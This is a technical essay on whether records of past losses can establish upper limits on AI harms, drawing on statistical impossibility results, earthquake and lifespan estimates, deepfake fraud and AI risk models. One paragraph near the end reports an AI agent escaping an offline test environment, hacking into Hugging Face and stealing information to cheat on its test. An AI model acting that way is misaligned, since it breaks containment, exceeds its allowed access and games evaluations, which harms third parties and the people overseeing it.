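However long the record, a small enough probability of a loss above the limit can go undetected. Suppose a test uses n incidents and confirms a false limit at most 5% of the time. Take a distribution with no losses above the limit, and move a probability ε to a loss above it. The n incidents miss the moved part with probability (1 − ε)^n, which approaches 1 as ε shrinks. The data are then almost always the same in both cases, so the test confirms the limit almost equally often. It therefore confirms a true limit at most 5% of the time, no more often than a test that ignores the data and confirms the limit at random one time in 20.

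*A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf, 2026) gives the general condition behind this result. It scores a test by adding its worst-case chance of a false rejection to its worst-case chance of a missed one, so random guessing scores 1. The lowest score any test can approach is 1 minus the distance between the two hypotheses. To define that distance, the paper takes mixtures of distributions from each hypothesis and finds the closest pair; the distance is roughly the largest difference between the probabilities the pair gives to any one event. The distance between "no loss exceeds M" and "some losses exceed M" is zero because the share of losses above M can be arbitrarily small, so no test can score better than random guessing.

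The two hypotheses are easier to tell apart if the alternative requires a minimum share of incidents to exceed M. Suppose that share is 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 incidents, the distance between the hypotheses is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 0.1, so the best possible test is barely better than guessing. With 30,000 incidents, the distance is 0.95, and the two error rates can add up to as little as 0.05.

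### Whether any limit exists

Claims about whether a limit exists are harder to test, because no single observation contradicts them. Every finite sample has a largest value, so every sample is compatible with a limit somewhere above that value and with no limit at all.

Delattre and Rosenbaum (2012), in *Testing the finiteness of the support of a distribution*, proved that no consistent test can separate bounded from unbounded distributions using independent draws of whole numbers, such as losses in dollars. A normal test must keep its error rate below, say, 5% for all bounded distributions at the same sample size, and the sliver argument already rules that out. Delattre and Rosenbaum require only that the error rate eventually falls to 5% for each bounded distribution, however large a sample that takes. They show that every test of this kind still fails to detect some unbounded distribution.

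The proof builds that distribution in stages, to suit whichever test someone proposes:

1. Start with a distribution that has only finitely many possible losses. It is bounded, so at some sample size the test wrongly calls it unbounded only about 5% of the time.
2. Add one larger loss, with a probability so small that a sample of that size will almost certainly miss it.
3. The new distribution is still bounded, so there is a larger sample size at which the test again errs only about 5% of the time. Add a still larger and much rarer loss that a sample of this size will almost certainly miss.
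4. Continue forever.

The finished distribution has no largest loss. But at each of the chosen sample sizes, the sample almost certainly contains none of the losses added later, so it looks like a sample from a bounded distribution. At those sizes, the test therefore classifies the finished distribution as unbounded only about 5% of the time. It may do better at sizes in between, but it fails again at every later chosen size. Similarly, a test that rarely classifies unbounded distributions as bounded will keep failing to recognize some bounded distribution.

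Delattre and Rosenbaum illustrate the difficulty with a natural test that compares the largest values in two halves of the sample. If losses, counted in whole dollars, have a limit, both halves will eventually contain the largest possible loss, and the two maxima will agree. If there is no limit, the probability of agreement can't converge to 1 as the sample grows, but for some distributions it repeatedly comes arbitrarily close. In these distributions, each new record is so much rarer than the last that both halves contain the current record many times before the next one occurs.

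A test becomes possible again if the analyst knows that any limit on losses is at most some number N. A loss above N then shows that there is no limit, and if there is none, such a loss will eventually appear. But N has to come from outside the sample, and knowing it doesn't let the analyst verify that losses are bounded, because an unbounded distribution could have an arbitrarily small share of its losses above N.

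The world's population and wealth already limit AI harms, so we don't need a statistical test to show that some limit exists. The theorem shows that an analyst can't establish from losses alone that a particular harm pathway has its own limit before estimating where that limit is.

### What makes a hypothesis verifiable

Genin and Kelly (2017) prove in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* that, under mild conditions, data can verify a hypothesis exactly when the hypothesis is open in the weak topology. A hypothesis is open if, whenever it is true of a distribution, it is also true of every distribution close enough to that one. In the weak topology, two distributions are close if they give nearly the same probabilities to ranges of outcomes.

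The reason is the same as in the trillion-dollar example. If there are false hypotheses arbitrarily close to a true one, then for any sample size, at least one of them produces almost the same samples as the true one, and a test that usually confirms the truth will usually confirm that falsehood too. Genin and Kelly give the example of the hypothesis that a coin lands heads exactly half the time. It can be refuted but not verified, because no number of tosses can exclude every small bias, such as a 50.0001% chance of heads.

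The complement of an open hypothesis is closed, and closed hypotheses can be refuted. "No loss exceeds $1 billion" is closed because any distribution that violates it puts positive probability above $1 billion, and so do all distributions close enough to that distribution. The hypothesis isn't open, because moving even a tiny amount of probability above $1 billion makes it false.

The set of harm distributions with some finite upper limit is neither open nor closed, because an arbitrarily small change to any distribution can change whether it is bounded. Moving tiny amounts of probability to ever higher levels of harm makes a bounded distribution unbounded, and cutting off an unbounded distribution at a high enough level makes it bounded.

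Genin and Kelly call a weaker standard verifiability in the limit. A hypothesis meets it if some method's guesses settle on the hypothesis when it is true and never settle on it when it is false, with no control over errors along the way. "Some limit exists" meets this standard because it means that the limit is at most $1, or at most $2, and so on, and each of those claims is closed. If losses are counted in whole dollars, a suitable method is to always guess that the limit is the largest loss so far. When losses are bounded, this guess eventually becomes correct and stays correct. When they are unbounded, it keeps changing. But nobody can ever tell whether the guess has changed for the last time.

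The claim that no limit exists fails even this weaker standard. If the claim met the standard, Genin and Kelly's results would imply that some method eventually gives the right answer for every distribution, and Delattre and Rosenbaum's construction rules out such a method.

| Claim | Verifiable | Refutable | Verifiable in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss exceeds $1 billion | No | Yes | Yes |
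| Some limit exists | No | No | Yes |
| No limit exists | No | No | No |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 losses exceed $1 billion | Yes | Yes, unless the share is exactly 1 in 10,000 | Yes |

### The average loss

The average loss has the same problem. Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that if the only assumption is that the mean is finite, no test of its value can reject a false hypothesis more often than it rejects a true one. Under the same assumption, any confidence interval that always has two finite ends has a confidence level of zero, because for some distributions it almost always misses the true mean. *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (Bertanha and Moreira, 2016) groups these results with many later ones of the same type.

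For losses, only half of this problem remains, because a loss can't be negative. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, study tests that work for any nonnegative data, however heavy the tail. One of them tests the claim that the mean is at most m by calculating

p = min over t of Π 1/(1 − t + t·x_i/m), with t between 0 and 1.

Π means that the terms for all the losses x_i are multiplied together. One can read the formula as a bet in which a gambler stakes a share t of their money on each loss and gets back x_i/m for every dollar staked. If the mean is at most m, the gambler can't expect to come out ahead, so large winnings are evidence that the mean is above m. Zhu and Duchi prove that p is a valid p-value at any sample size.

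The test rejects every mean up to about $19,000 at the 5% level when applied to the invented list of ten losses from the beginning, which average $200,000. The company can therefore be 95% confident that its true mean loss is at least $19,000, but it can't give any upper limit. If 1 incident in 1,000 caused a loss of $1 trillion, the mean would be about $1 billion, and a sample of ten incidents would not include such a loss 99% of the time. Unless something else limits the losses, data can only set a lower limit on the average harm.

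### What an assumed curve adds

The impossibility theorems allow every possible distribution, including ones constructed to make a particular test fail. Most statistical work excludes such distributions by assuming a family of curves. If the losses above a threshold follow a generalized Pareto distribution, they have a finite upper limit when the shape parameter ξ is negative. A confidence interval for ξ that lies wholly below zero is then evidence of such a limit.

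Showing that a harm is bounded, meaning that the tail's shape parameter ξ is negative, takes a moderate amount of data. The standard error of the estimate of ξ is approximately (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of exceedances. If the true ξ is −0.2, about 125 exceedances give an 80% chance of excluding zero. If it is −0.1, the same chance requires about 640.

The conclusion depends on the assumed form. As explained earlier, a normal distribution can give a slightly negative estimate of ξ although it has no endpoint. With a few thousand exceedances, the interval for ξ would usually lie wholly below zero, and more data at the same threshold would make the analyst more certain of a limit that doesn't exist.

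Whether data can show that a harm is bounded also depends on the process being stable. The Yahoo theft far exceeded the maximum that Wheatley and colleagues calculated for data breaches, even though their estimate of ξ was five standard errors below zero, apparently very strong evidence of a maximum.

Another approach is to assume a particular unbounded curve and test whether the data fit better if it is cut off at some limit. The fit is best when the limit equals the largest loss on record. Raschke (2018), in *Consideration of prior information in the inference*, shows that as the assumed limit rises from there, the likelihood (the probability of the data given that limit) falls at first but then levels off at a constant above zero. In one of his examples, a catalogue has 4,000 earthquakes above magnitude 2.5, and the largest is 6.5. By his formula, these data are only about 1.5 times as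 probable under a limit of exactly 6.5 as under no limit.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many events the unbounded curve predicts above the largest one observed. If it predicts E such events and none occurred, the data favor a limit by at most about e^E to 1. Suppose an insurer has 100 losses above $1 million, the largest is $100 million, and the unbounded curve is a power law with α = 1. The curve predicts one loss above $100 million, so the data favor a limit by at most about 2.7 to 1. If the insurer had 1,000 losses and still none above $100 million, the maximum ratio would be about 23,000 to 1.

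Even that ratio shows only that the original power law is wrong above $100 million, not that a hard limit is right. Sornette and Sornette's *General theory of the modified Gutenberg-Richter law for large seismic moments* compares a hard cut-off with a soft one, in which an exponential factor bends the power law down beyond some size. For the exponent usual for earthquakes, exceeding that size is about ten times less likely than under the pure power law, and exceeding seven times that size is about ten thousand times less likely. A soft cut-off therefore produces the same lack of very large events without a maximum size.

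They also correct a common argument that earthquakes need some such cut-off. A pure power law would give earthquakes an infinite mean, and many seismologists had concluded that this would require infinite energy. But the total energy released over any finite period is finite even when the mean isn't. An infinite mean implies only that the total grows faster than the length of the record, so whether the mean is finite remains an open question until observations settle it.

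A Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a prior distribution of plausible limits, can't avoid the problem. Because the likelihood never falls to zero, Raschke's estimate of the limit goes to infinity as the prior becomes wider. His estimates also often differed by 0.2 magnitudes, about a factor of two in energy, between priors that had the same mean and spread but different shapes. He proposes an alternative that always gives a finite answer because it leaves out the possibility that there is no limit and rescales the rest. It therefore can't provide evidence that a limit exists.

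### The largest possible earthquake

Earthquakes are a good test of these methods. Seismologists have long catalogues, a well-studied curve and physical reasons to expect a limit, since faults are finite. AI losses have a much shorter record and no comparable theory.

Gas extraction has caused earthquakes in the Dutch province of Groningen since 1986. In 1995 the Dutch meteorological institute put the largest possible magnitude there at 3.3. It raised the figure to 3.8 in 1998 and 3.9 in 2004, and in 2012 an earthquake of magnitude 3.6 exceeded the original estimate. At a workshop in 2016, experts gave estimates from 3.8 to 5.0. An earthquake at the top of that range releases about 60 times as much energy as one at the bottom. The experts added that the magnitude could reach 7.25 if the extraction set off natural stresses in the rock, though they had no evidence of this.

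Beirlant and colleagues applied nine statistical methods to 250 Groningen earthquakes of at least magnitude 1.5. Their estimates of the maximum magnitude agreed closely, from 3.61 to 3.80, all just above the largest earthquake on record. The highest 90% upper limit was 4.50. In simulations with a true maximum of 4.5, all but one of the methods underestimated it on average, so their agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right.

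One of the upper limits on Groningen's maximum earthquake magnitude goes from finite to infinite with a small increase in the confidence level. It assumes that magnitudes follow an exponential distribution cut off at the maximum. The limit is 4.32 at 90% confidence but infinite at any level above about 94%, because a distribution with no cut-off would have about a 6% chance of producing 250 earthquakes with none larger than 3.6. At the usual 95% standard, the method can't rule out that Groningen has no maximum.

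Holschneider, Zöller and Hainzl (2011), in *Estimation of the maximum magnitude*, found that earthquake catalogues often give no finite confidence interval for the maximum magnitude, even when one assumes that a maximum exists and knows the form of the magnitude distribution. Zöller and Holschneider (2016) considered best and worst cases and concluded, in the words of their title, that *the earthquake history in a fault zone tells us almost nothing* about that maximum.

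Combining data from the whole world helps somewhat. Corral and Serra (2019), in *Time window to constrain the corner value of the global seismic-moment distribution*, used a catalogue that begins in 1977 and contains more than 200 earthquakes a year above magnitude 5.75. The largest is the 2011 Tohoku earthquake, at magnitude 9.1. They assumed that earthquake sizes follow a power law with a hard cut-off, and tested which maximum sizes were compatible with the catalogue at the 95% level.

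| Data from 1977 to | Largest earthquake | Compatible maxima |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2012 | 9.1 | 9.1 to infinity |
| End of 2017 | 9.1 | 9.1 to 10.8 |
| 2047, if the largest is still 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 to 9.5 |
| 2047, if the largest is 9.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 to 10.3 |
| 2047, if the largest is 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 to infinity |

The upper limit became finite between 2012 and 2017 because the record grew longer without an earthquake above magnitude 9.1. Under a power law with no cut-off, the chance of such a record fell from a little over 3% to about 2%, below the 2.5% threshold that Corral and Serra used. One very large earthquake would make the limit infinite again, as the last row shows.

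A quiet period can also give an interval that is too narrow. If no earthquake exceeds magnitude 9.1 before 2097, the method will put the maximum between 9.1 and 9.3. Corral and Serra point out that this interval would exclude the magnitude 9.5 earthquake in Chile in 1960, which occurred before the catalogue began.

Researchers disagree about how many years of data are needed to estimate the maximum earthquake magnitude precisely. Zöller estimated that one version of the problem needed more than 200,000 years. Corral and Serra reply that this calculation wrongly keeps the largest observed earthquake fixed while the record grows. By their method, if the true maximum is 9.5, the range of likely estimates would shrink to 0.4 magnitudes by 2042 and to 0.2 by 2147. Their figures are more convincing, but they assume that a hard cut-off is the right model and that earthquakes keep the same distribution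 for 170 years. Corral and Serra also fitted two curves with soft cut-offs, which have no maximum magnitude, and could not rule out either from the data.

Pisarenko and colleagues estimate the largest earthquake in a set period instead of the absolute maximum. In one analysis, they divided the Japanese record into 200-day blocks and fitted an extreme value distribution to the largest magnitude in each, which gave a ξ of −0.19 with a standard error of 0.07. The estimate is more than two standard errors below zero, but it isn't evidence that magnitudes have a limit, because they had assumed from the start that ξ was negative.

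The same analysis estimated the absolute maximum magnitude at 9.57, with a standard error of 0.86. It also estimated that the largest earthquake in ten years has a 90% chance of staying below a magnitude of 8.34, with a standard error of 0.32. The absolute maximum is harder to estimate because so few earthquakes come near it. At the estimated value of ξ, only about 1 in 180,000 earthquakes above a threshold would fall in the last tenth of the range between that threshold and the maximum.

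Their catalogue ended in 2007, and within four years the Tohoku earthquake reached magnitude 9.1, well above 8.34. This is only a rough check, since the Japanese catalogue uses a different magnitude scale and a 90% level should be exceeded in one decade out of ten. But it shows that replacing the absolute maximum makes an estimate more stable, though still not safe to treat as a limit.

### The limit of human life

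Researchers on aging have had a similar dispute. In 2016 Dong, Milholland and Vijg looked at the highest age at death reported each year in France, Japan, Britain and the United States. It rose until about 1995 and then leveled off. They inferred a natural limit of about 115 years and estimated that the chance of anyone living past 125 in a given year was below 1 in 10,000.

The following year, Rootzén and Zholud applied extreme value theory to individual ages at death above 110. They found a ξ close to zero, which means an exponential tail, and a yearly risk of dying of about 47% that did not rise with age. They concluded that human life is short but has no limit.

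The two sides of the lifespan debate use "limit" differently. Jeanne Calment died in 1997 at the age of 122, so one side's limit of 115 can't be a right endpoint and is closer to a ceiling on the typical yearly record. Even if lifespan has no endpoint, as the other side argues, extreme ages can still be very unlikely. If people have a 53% chance of surviving each year after 110, about 1 in 2,000 of those who reach 110 also reach 122, and about 1 in 330,000 reach 130.

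An estimate of ξ near zero doesn't prove that human lifespan has no limit. With 500 people the standard error would be about 0.045, so it would be hard to distinguish a ξ of 0 from one of −0.05, which would imply a limit of about 142 years. Waiting for a record wouldn't settle the dispute soon. If 300 people a year reached 110, someone would live past 125 about once in 45 years at Rootzén and Zholud's death rate, but less than once in 10,000 years under the estimate by Dong and colleagues. Medicine could change the distribution before then.

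### Whether a small enough probability will do

One can reply that, in practice, it is enough to show that a loss above M is sufficiently unlikely, even if not impossible, and that data can verify this. If none of 30,000 independent and comparable incidents causes a loss above M, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 such incidents would.

The reply is right for many purposes. For example, an insurer that caps each payout at $10 million needs only about 3,000 claims, all below the cap, to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 will reach it.

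The reply is weaker when someone has to bear the whole loss, because the probability they can safely ignore then depends on how large the loss could be. A trillion-dollar loss with a probability of 1 in a billion per incident still adds $1,000 to the expected loss per incident, and showing that such a loss is even rarer would take about 3 billion incidents without one. If the possible loss has no known limit, no probability above zero is small enough to guarantee that the expected loss stays below a given figure.

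Loss data provide the weakest evidence about harms that no one could recover from. Suppose a society wants to keep the chance of a ruinous AI incident below 1 in 1,000 a year. If there are 100,000 incidents a year, the share that are ruinous must be below 1 in 100 million, and showing this takes 300 million incidents, or 3,000 years of data. With ten times as many incidents a year, the data would accumulate ten times as fast, but the ruinous share would have to be ten times smaller, so it would still take 3,000 years. AI systems change within months, so no record of losses can provide this assurance. Any justified confidence that such a harm is bounded or rare enough must therefore rest partly on knowledge of what the systems can do.

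## Bounds that come from knowledge outside the record

Past losses alone can't show that a harm has a limit, but knowing how the harm happens sometimes can. Someone who breaks into a bank account can steal at most the balance plus any overdraft. This limit holds from the day the account opens, before there is any data on thefts. It applies only to the stolen money, though, and the total harm can be larger if the owner then can't pay wages.

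A harm can also be limited because it has no way to spread. Taleb and colleagues argue that analysts can tell whether damage could spread through a system by studying its connections, without estimating probabilities. They consider the harm from nuclear power comparatively limited and the harm from genetically modified crops potentially global. By the same reasoning, an AI system that runs one machine in a factory and has no network connection can do little damage elsewhere.

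Such limits hold only while the facts behind them remain true. The owner can add money to the account, or the factory can connect the machine to the internet.

### A capped transfer in an uncapped fraud

In January 2024 a finance employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer. He then joined a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a colleague. According to the South China Morning Post, the callers told him to make 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million to five bank accounts over a week. Fortune (2024) reported a loss of $25.6 million.

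The average transfer was about $1.7 million. Suppose that all 15 were this size and that Arup's bank had blocked any transfer above $2 million. None would have exceeded the cap, and Arup would still have lost $25.6 million. A limit of $5 million a week on the whole account would have stopped the fraud after two transfers, limiting the loss to $3.4 million.

A limit on each account doesn't cap the total an AI system can steal across accounts. Suppose a system makes the same call to 1,000 companies in a week, each with the $5 million limit, and deceives one in 20. It can steal $250 million without breaking the limit on any transfer or account. If a flaw in a payment tool they all use lets every attempt through, it can steal $5 billion. An incident that reaches N accounts, each with a limit of c, can cause a loss of at most N·c. The tail therefore depends on how large N can get before someone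 stops the system.

*AI Catastrophe Risk* (Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, 2026), a report from the insurance analytics company CyberCube, describes deepfake fraud like Arup's as tailored to one organization. But it also describes an unsophisticated attacker who used AI to break into more than 600 network security devices in at least 55 countries in early 2026. The attacker exploited weak passwords, and AI made it practical to look for them on that scale. If AI makes deepfake video calls practical on a similar scale, N could grow quickly.

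If an analyst records each company's theft as a separate incident, no recorded loss will exceed $5 million, but a bank that has to refund all 1,000 companies must cover their combined losses.

An insurance limit caps the insurer's loss on a policy but leaves the harm unchanged. A policy with a $10 million limit would have paid $10 million of Arup's loss and left the company with the other $15.6 million. The insurer could still lose $10 billion on 1,000 such policies if one system defrauded every customer.

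### The shadow mean

Some harms have a known ceiling so far above the recorded losses that it hardly affects the data. A war can't kill more people than are alive, but the largest wars on record look like draws from a power law with an infinite mean. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, propose a way to estimate the mean in such cases. If Y is the death toll, L the smallest toll in the analysis and H the ceiling, they calculate

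Z = L − H·ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)].

The new variable Z has no upper limit. With a ceiling of 7.2 billion people, a war that kills 100 million has a Z of about 101 million, so the transformation barely changes the recorded wars. A war that killed half of humanity would have a Z of 5 billion, and one that left 10 million survivors would have a Z of 47 billion.

Because Z is unbounded, Cirillo and Taleb can fit a GPD with a positive ξ to it without contradicting the ceiling. They then reverse the transformation to get a distribution for Y, which has a finite mean. They call this the shadow mean, because the data don't show it directly:

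L + (H − L)·e^s·s^α·Γ(1 − α, s), where s = ασ/H.

Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function, which a computer can evaluate.

They applied the method to 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015, after scaling each death toll to today's population. For conflicts above 145,000 deaths, they estimated a ξ of 1.59 and a shadow mean of 36.9 million deaths, about twice the sample average of 17.7 million. Raising the ceiling to 9 billion people increased the shadow mean only to 40.4 million. But putting their published values of ξ and σ into the formula gives a shadow mean of about 30.5 million, so the sample average may underestimate the true mean by less than they report.

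The figures for epidemics have a larger problem. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) reports a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people, compared with a sample average of 13.9 million. But the paper's tail fit, based on 25 epidemics, has an estimated σ of 1.17 million, which gives a shadow mean of about 57 million. The published figure matches a σ of about 0.21 million, which the paper's equations give for a curve covering all 72 epidemics in the data. Cirillo and Taleb therefore seem to have compared a mean for epidemics of all sizes with a sample average for large ones. The fit is also very uncertain, because ξ is estimated at 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52. A 95% interval therefore includes values below 1, for which even the unbounded curve has a finite mean.

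Corral objects that nothing known about epidemics justifies this particular transformation. He shows that it moves all the probability above the ceiling to just below it, although Taleb and Cirillo describe it as smoother than cutting the curve off. Every Z above H corresponds to a death toll of at least 63% of humanity. In his comparison of curves, described earlier, about 1 in 700 large epidemics would be that deadly under this method, and those epidemics would account for about 10 million of the method's mean of 26.5 million deaths. Across all the curves he tried, which he considers equally arbitrary, the mean ranges from 2.7 million to 29.9 million.

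Corral also considers the world population a poor ceiling for an epidemic, because a disease usually dies out long before it reaches everyone. The more useful limit is how far the disease can spread, and estimating that would require data on where the deaths occurred.

His criticism is convincing, and it applies to AI losses whose only known ceiling is the world's wealth. A nearby ceiling is much more informative. If a payment cap is ten times the threshold, about a quarter of the losses from a power law with the same α would reach it. The analyst could then see from the record what happens at the ceiling instead of guessing.

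### How AI risk modelers fill the gap

Many AI harm pathways have no nearby upper limit on losses and too few recorded losses to fit a tail. Risk modelers have tried using expert judgment, written scenarios and data on other technologies instead.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine types of cyberattack, from simple phishing to espionage by governments. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. For ransomware attacks on small businesses, nine security experts estimated how these numbers would change as AI solved harder tasks in two hacking tests. Language models playing experts supplied the estimates for the other eight types. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected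 harm. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

The models produce a range for the average annual harm, which gives little information about the tail. An average of $100 million a year could come from 100 attacks a year that cost $1 million each, or from a 1% annual chance of a $10 billion attack. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the damage per attack probably has a heavy tail and suggest modeling it separately in future, because people find it hard to allow for extreme events when they estimate an average. They found that the range from the human experts became more heavy-tailed as the assumed AI capabilities increased, while the range from the language models did not. This is a reason to be cautious about using language models to judge extreme risks.

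Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, try to include disasters that have never happened. They take their example from the US terrorism insurance program, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium over part of Atlanta. For AI, they propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters separately estimate the probability and cost of each. The two groups then repeat the process, and each round moves some events from "unimagined" to "imagined". To add up the losses over a period t, they start from a standard insurance model:

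X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t).

N(t) is the random number of disasters in the period, and each Z is the loss from one of them. In Carpenter and colleagues' simplest example, losses follow a thin-tailed exponential distribution, so a heavy tail appears only if the modeler assumes one. They show mathematically that, under certain assumptions, the process gives better estimates than past events alone. That advantage depends on how well underwriters can price an unprecedented event. The worst scenario in the collection is not an upper bound on losses, because the collection leaves out disasters that nobody has imagined.

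Borrowed data offer another starting point. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes beginning with the loss distribution of a similar process without AI. In one example, an AI-driven robot takes over picking goods in a warehouse, and the analyst starts from data on older robots. To allow for failures that only AI would cause, the analyst mixes in a heavy tail:

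F_AI(t) = (1 − ε)·F_old(t) + ε·F_tail(t).

Here F_old is the distribution for the older robots, F_tail is a GPD with a positive ξ, and ε is the small probability of an extreme failure. Experts choose the initial values of ε and ξ, and the analyst revises them as data on the AI system arrive.

The revisions will improve the estimates for ordinary losses long before they improve the tail estimate. If ε is 1 in 10,000, even 100,000 operations would produce only about ten extreme failures. With ten failures and a true ξ of 0.8, the standard error of the estimated ξ would be nearly 0.6, so the estimated tail would depend mostly on what the experts assumed. Because the method makes those assumptions explicit, an insurer can at least see how much a different ξ would change the price.

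CyberCube's report is at an earlier stage. Laux and colleagues sort AI losses into six "event families":

- legal exposure from a model's design or training data
- wrong or harmful output that a person then acts on
- bad decisions by AI systems that act on their own
- physical damage and injury
- attacks that use or exploit AI
- failures in the AI supply chain, such as an outage at a model provider.

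The report's subtitle calls it a framework for quantifying AI risk, but the report assigns no probabilities or loss sizes to the families. It includes a grid for recording which of 11 types of insurance policy would cover each family, but Hinton (2026) points out in *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* that CyberCube leaves every square for insurers to fill in. CyberCube sells risk analytics to insurers, so it benefits if they consider AI a new type of risk that needs new tools.

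The classification is still useful for finding bounds, because it separates losses that stay within one company from supply-chain failures that could affect every user of a model. Laux and colleagues also point out that an outside scan can show an insurer that a company uses Claude, but can't easily show what for. The largest possible loss is far greater if an AI agent can pay invoices than if it can only draft them, and the insurer can learn which is true only with the company's cooperation.

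### When the argument for a bound is wrong

A bound based on mechanism is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts calculate the probability of a disaster, the result assumes that their argument is sound. If X means that the disaster happens and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

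P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A),

where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose a safety report puts the probability of a disaster at 1 in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the disaster. The probability is then just over 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

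Someone who claims a strict bound is claiming that P(X | A) is zero, so all the remaining risk comes from the second term. Suppose a bank says its software makes it impossible for an AI agent to pay out more than $5 million a week. If the limit has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of not working as described, and such a failure has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a $1 billion loss, the chance of that loss is 1 in 100,000 a year. This adds $10,000 a year to the bank's expected losses, although the claimed bound implies it adds nothing.

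Serious flaws in scientific work are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also describe the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The bomb produced 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

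Laux and colleagues describe a recent example from AI testing. In July 2026, an AI agent based on a new OpenAI model was working on a test problem in an offline environment. It found previously unknown software bugs that let it reach other OpenAI computers, including one with internet access. It then broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to steal information that would help it cheat on the test. Anyone estimating the worst possible harm beforehand could reasonably have assumed that the agent would stay inside the offline environment.

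Ord and colleagues argue that when an unreliable argument gives a risk an extremely low probability, it is more likely to understate the risk than overstate it, because almost any other value would be higher. They accept the objection that, in general, an unreliable argument could just as easily do either.

A flaw in a safety argument doesn't mean that the disaster is likely. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth. It suggests a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that the safety assessment is wrong, and concludes that this chance makes up most of the upper bound on the risk. The bound is valid but very loose, since a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. An older accelerator, the RHIC, ran for five years before two researchers found a gap in its safety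 argument. The original argument put the risk of one type of disaster below 2 in a billion a year. After correcting the flaw, the researchers put the risk from accelerators below 1 in a trillion a year.

The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. Ord and colleagues praise a later analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, which gave three reasons black holes would not destroy the Earth, each meant to hold even if the previous ones failed. If three arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in a billion.

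The independence of safeguards is easy to overestimate. According to Laux and colleagues, the Arup employee was suspicious of the first message until he saw and heard what seemed to be a dozen or more colleagues on the call. That many colleagues would have been strong confirmation if they had been independent, but the same criminals controlled all of them. Calling the chief financial officer on a known number would have been a better check. Similarly, a second AI model that reviews the first model's payments adds little protection if the same trick deceives both.

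### Who has to prove the bound

No argument for a bound is certain, so people have to decide how much doubt is acceptable and who must reduce it. Taleb and colleagues place the burden of proof on those who propose an action, but only when the harm could spread widely and be irreversible. For local harms, they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

One of their two main reasons is that waiting for evidence of total ruin can't work, because the evidence arrives only when it is too late to use. The other is that ruin lasts forever, so they treat its harm as infinite, and no finite benefit can justify even a tiny probability of it.

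Taleb and colleagues wanted severe limits on genetically modified crops, and their critics mostly wrote about those crops. An article in the Daily Maverick (2019) compares the group's rule to imprisoning people on suspicion unless they can prove their innocence. But courts require strong proof of guilt because convicting an innocent person is such a serious mistake. If wrongly approving a technology could cause ruin and wrongly delaying it would lose a few years of benefits, the same reasoning puts the burden of proof on those who want to approve it.

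Other critics argue that refusing a technology can be dangerous too. An essay in *Nassim Taleb ducks out of debate on GMO safety* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2016) objects that a ban would give up known benefits because of unproven claims of ruin. The NESS (2014), a skeptics' website, adds that farmers would have to rely more on other technologies, which could be riskier. This objection exposes a flaw in the argument from infinite harm. If a rejected technology might have prevented a fatal pandemic, rejecting it also carries some chance of ruin. Both choices then have infinite expected harm, so the argument can't favor either.

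Ord and colleagues faced a similar complaint, that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it is harmless. They replied that without a plausible way for dropping the pencil to destroy the world, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. Precaution therefore needs at least a plausible mechanism for harm.

Critics of Taleb and colleagues deny that harm from modified crops could spread. The NESS sees no scientific reason to think that transferred genes are inherently risky, and Genetic Literacy Project's *Nassim Taleb’s Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped “GMO” pseudo-category* (2015) disputes that the crops belong in one category at all. These objections are about crops and don't refute the precautionary principle, but they show that it can't settle a dispute about whether a harm could spread.

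*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) applies to AI the principle that the larger a possible disaster, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. The usual objection is "Pascal's mugging", in which someone can justify any demand by describing a terrible enough outcome, however unlikely. The paper's response is that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny. It also defends rough expert estimates, on the grounds that doing nothing is also a choice and that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either.

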